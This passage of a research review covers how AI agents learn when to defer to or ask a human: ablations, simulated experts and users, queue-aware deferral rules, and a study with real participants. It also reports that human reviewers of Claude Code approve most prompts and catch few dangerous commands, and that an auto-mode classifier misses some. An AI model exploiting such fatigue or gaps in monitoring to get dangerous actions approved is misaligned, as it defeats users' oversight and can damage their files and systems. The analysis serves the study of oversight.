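| ALFWorld (household tasks), success | 96.3% | 95.5% | 40.3% |
| WebShop (online shopping), score out of 100 | 66.9 | 68.1 | 66.3 |
| SOPBench (customer service), success | 83.2% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

Removing the gate made the agent fail 74 more of the 134 tasks in ALFWorld, but made little or no difference elsewhere. The small effect is unsurprising on SOPBench, where the small model made 98 per cent of the choices even with the gate. In ALFWorld, the gate let the small model make only half of the choices, and a bad choice early in a search can spoil all the later steps.

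But removing the gate changes how often the small model defers as well as which choices it defers. To separate the two, Li, He and colleagues took choices recorded from the larger model and compared the gate with a random rule that left the small model the same number of them:

| Test | Choices left to the small model | Disagreements per 100 choices, gate | Disagreements per 100 choices, random |
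|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 50.4% | 3.8 | 16.0 |
| WebShop | 41.4% | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| SOPBench | 98.0% | 7.1 | 8.4 |

In ALFWorld, the gate cut disagreements with the larger model by about three quarters, so the small model's confidence helps identify which choices it should hand over. Disagreement with the larger model isn't always an error, though. The control used recorded choices without playing out any tasks, so it doesn't show how many tasks random deferral would have completed. Piatrashyn and colleagues ran such a test in ALFWorld with a different pair of models, and random deferral got most of the benefit.

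AnyS1 involves no RL, but it shows that details of SFT can change deferral without changing accuracy. Its training uses label smoothing, which gives the correct option 90 per cent of the target probability and spreads the remaining 10 per cent evenly over all the options. Without smoothing, accuracy stayed at about 82 per cent, but the average calibration error rose from 0.09 to 0.15, and agreement with the reference answers among the choices that passed the gate fell from 97.7 to 92.4 per cent.

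*Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the option not to act. Its model edits written instructions for agents and can normally leave them unchanged. Forcing it to make an edit every time lowered its results on all three benchmarks, though they remained fairly good. Replacing the reward that tied each edit to later improvement had a larger effect, leaving results close to those of supervised fine-tuning alone.

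### Which claims about SFT and RL survive?

The evidence supports starting with SFT when RL has to learn from the model's own attempts. DoC and *Illusion of Alignment* both did much worse without it. HILA tries every available action during training, so it may not need SFT first. CIGAsk has no ablation that tests whether SFT helps.

RL can improve an agent's choice of when to ask or wait, but only if the reward covers that choice. In CIGAsk, the clearest example, rewarding only good answers produced very few questions. Human labelling of the ambiguous requests also contributed to the improvement. For HILA, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that penalizing deferrals makes them less frequent.

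Yang and colleagues' claim that RL teaches the agent when to ask, while SFT reduces its need to ask, is plausible but unproven. The trained model became better at solving problems and deferred less, but without an SFT-only run and a random control, it is unclear how much of either change required both methods together.

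## What changes when the expert is a real person?

In most of the training experiments described so far, another language model plays the human who answers questions or takes over decisions. HILA's prompt describes deferring as asking "a human expert", but Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini supply the solutions for their Llama agents, and the stronger GPT-4o for their Qwen agents. GPT-4o also played the user when Li and colleagues trained CIGAsk. In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues used a Llama model that answers only questions matching a listed gap, and *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) has a similar rule for its simulated user.

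These stand-ins lack much of what makes real people costly or unreliable to consult:

| Real people may... | HILA | HiL-Bench | CIGAsk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take hours to reply | No | No | No |
| Get tired or lose patience | No | No | Objects to vague questions but never gives up |
| Know only part of the answer | Yes | No | No |
| Give a wrong answer | Yes | Only if it misreads the question | Mainly when a weak model plays the user |

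A simulated expert who always replies at once makes asking look more attractive than it would be at work. The matching rule can make asking look less attractive, because a helpful colleague might understand a clumsy question or mention something the agent didn't think to ask. A penalty for each question can represent the person's time, but it doesn't make the simulated expert's replies less careful after many questions, as a real person's may become.

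### A weaker expert

Yang and colleagues tested HILA with three models as the expert. The scores with GPT-4o-mini are identical to those of the untrained system, so they apparently ran this test before any training:

| Expert | GSM8K | AMC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 83.33% | 17.50% | 66.84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.15% | 33.33% | 68.30% |
| GPT-4o | 89.76% | 36.67% | 72.28% |

Switching the expert from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o raised every score, but each gain was within the margin of error. Switching to GPT-3.5-turbo clearly lowered the scores on both mathematics tests. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the expert, the system scored slightly lower on GSM8K and MMLU than a standard debate between Llama agents with no expert.

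Under the rule for a fallible expert, the agents should have deferred less often to GPT-3.5-turbo. But their prompt didn't describe the expert's ability, and they had no training to learn it from. A trained agent could make a similar mistake if its developer replaced the expert after training, because it would have learned when to defer based on the old expert's accuracy.

### When deferrals pile up

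A person can also be too busy to help. Saketos and colleagues model an expert with a queue, where each deferral may delay others. They add the expected cost of this extra waiting, W, to the deferral cost in Chow's rule:

act only if p ≥ 1 − (c_l + W)/c_w

In their main experiments, an error costs 1, a deferral costs 0.25 and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. One question arrives in every round, but the expert has only a 35 per cent chance of finishing one. Without the queue, the threshold would be 75 per cent. For the last question in a run, their formulas give these thresholds:

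| Questions already waiting | Expected cost of extra waiting | Threshold for acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.23 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.66 | 9% |

Earlier in the run, the thresholds are the same or lower, because a deferral can also delay questions that haven't arrived yet. The queue holds at most eight questions, and when it is full, the model must answer alone.

The system must also learn how reliable the model is. It samples 20 answers to each question and uses the share that agree as a measure of confidence. It finds out whether the answer was right only after it defers the question and the expert has dealt with it. If a few lucky results make the model look reliable, the system may stop deferring and never discover its mistake. The proposed algorithm, KL-PBD, therefore uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, which makes it defer more until it has enough evidence.

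Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm on two sets of mathematics questions and one of medical questions. On the medical questions, agreement among the model's answers was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers from Qwen3-4B agreed, they were right only 79 per cent of the time. A policy that treated agreement as a measure of accuracy had an excess cost, meaning its cost above that of a policy that knows the model's true accuracy, 20 to 65 times that of the best version of the algorithm. On the mathematics questions, where agreement was more informative, this policy was competitive. Algorithms that ignored the queue generally did much worse whenever the expert could fall behind.

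No people took part in these tests, and the simulated expert was always right. A real expert with seven cases waiting might hurry and make more mistakes, which would be another reason to defer less.

### Simulators that behave more like people

Simulated users can be too helpful. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compares results on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests. The same GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks when the customers were real people, but 82.4 to 84.4 per cent when leading language models played them. An agent trained with such simulated users would get little practice with customers who give vague or incomplete answers.

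MIMESIS is a model trained to simulate a user. Phan and colleagues first trained it to predict what people said next in real conversations with AI assistants. They then fine-tuned it on conversations in which the users had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, they used RL to teach it 13 common behaviours, such as changing the requirements partway through and refusing to clarify.

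The 9-billion-parameter version of MIMESIS scored 94.0 on a benchmark that compares simulated conversations with human ones. Claude Opus 5, the best of the other models, scored 80.6. Phan and colleagues then trained agents in conversation with MIMESIS and tested them with nine other simulated users. These agents scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The score rose to 31.1 when a coaching model also turned the simulated user's private thoughts into feedback on each reply.

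The MIMESIS agents did better with all nine users, so they hadn't just adapted to the simulator they trained with. But all nine users were language models too, and the scores measure task success, not whether the agents asked at the right times.

### Trained in simulation, tested with people

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested their assistant with people. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, could ask a simulated user about the missing details before it wrote a full description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of hidden details its description recovered. During training it asked one question for each hidden detail, so a wasted question usually meant a missed detail.

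One version of the assistant trained with a patient user who answered every question. Another trained with an impatient user who, given a limit of B questions, had a (b/B)^1.5 chance of stopping by question b. With a limit of ten, for example, the chance of stopping by the fifth question was 35 per cent.

With a patient test user, the original model recovered 27.7 per cent of the hidden details, the patient-trained version 78.2 per cent and the impatient-trained version 76.4 per cent. All three recovered less than 19 per cent when they couldn't ask anything, so the training had improved their questions more than their guesses. Training with an impatient user had no clear advantage over training with a patient one, even when the test user was impatient. In that test, the impatient-trained version recovered 65.9 per cent and the patient-trained version 69.1 per cent.

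M R and colleagues then compared the original and patient-trained versions in a study with 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a picture, wrote a request for a copy of it and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. These are the averages per round:

| | Original assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
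| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity between the image and the target | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row shows how much closer the generated image came to the target after the questions, on a scale where 1 means identical. The trained assistant's gain was nearly twice as large, but both gains were small. The study did not measure whether people were happier with the result.

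This is good evidence that an assistant can learn from simulated users to ask real people better questions. It also shows that the number of questions is a poor measure of the burden on the person. People answered 43 per cent fewer questions from the trained assistant, but the conversations contained 37 per cent more words and took 18 per cent less time. A reward that subtracts a fixed amount per question would reflect only the drop in questions.

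The simulated impatience was also unrealistic because it didn't depend on the conversation. M R and colleagues suggest that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough, which would explain why they answered fewer questions when the questions were better.

The assistant kept asking until the person stopped it, so the study didn't test when to ask. In simulations where the trained assistants could decide when to stop, they asked too few questions and recovered about 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details. The participants also had the picture in front of them throughout, whereas a traveller or a travel clerk often has to answer without knowing all the facts.

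### Deployed agents

In everyday use, an agent's model may choose to stop and ask a person, and training can change that choice. The software around the model can also halt it before certain actions and wait for permission, whatever the model would have chosen. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does both. It originally asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

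Anthropic trains Claude to recognise its own uncertainty and ask for help, according to Darwin AI, a company that summarised Anthropic's study *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to CFA UK's repost of the study. Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent), gather diagnostic information (21 per cent) or clarify a vague request (13 per cent), according to Darwin AI.

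People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context (32 per cent of interruptions). The agent probably should have asked for it in some of these cases. The figures can't show how many of the agent's questions were necessary, or how much of this behaviour comes from training.

People supervise differently as they gain experience. When they were new to Claude Code, they approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and later in over 40 per cent. Their interruption rate also rose, from 5 to about 9 per cent, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Experienced users seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. This suits code they can easily restore, but an interruption may come too late if the agent has already deleted a database.

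### Do people read what they approve?

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands are probably safe, so a better test of users' care is how often they stop a dangerous one. In an Anthropic experiment described by the software vendor Hyrax, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

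That decline is direct evidence of approval fatigue, but people missed most of the dangerous commands from the start, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. The prompts are also often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without checking them, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

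These catch rates change when it is worth interrupting someone. Suppose a command has a chance d of being dangerous, the reviewer catches a share s of dangerous commands, and safe commands always go through. A prompt then prevents an expected loss of s × d × c_w and costs c_l, so it is worthwhile only if

d > 1/(s × R)

If a dangerous command is 100 times as costly as a prompt (R = 100), the minimum risk that justifies a prompt is as follows:

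| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Minimum risk |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 1% |
| Person early in a session | 17% | 6% |
| Person after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 20% |

If R is only 4, neither human reviewer catches enough for any prompt to be worthwhile. If the prompts cause the decline in attention, each unnecessary prompt also makes the next one less useful. A fixed deferral cost doesn't reflect this effect.

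Self-reports show the same pattern. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so knowing the risks evidently wasn't enough to make people check. The sample wasn't representative, and the survey didn't involve observing anyone at work.

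One response is to ask people less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that running commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do, cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84 per cent. Another is to replace most approvals with an automatic check. In August 2026, Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default on most of its subscription plans. In the experiment Hyrax describes, auto mode's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands and didn't get worse during a session. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constant approvals, but points out that it still lets 11 per cent through. Judging the classifier also requires knowing how often it blocks safe commands.

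People could also approve a whole plan instead of each command. Hyrax reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with about 3 per cent of individual prompts. Users may read plans more carefully, but plans may also need changing more often.

Records of human approvals would make poor training data for teaching an agent when to defer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than trust. If a developer labelled every approved action as one the agent could have taken without asking, the dangerous commands that tired reviewers approved would become examples of when not to ask.
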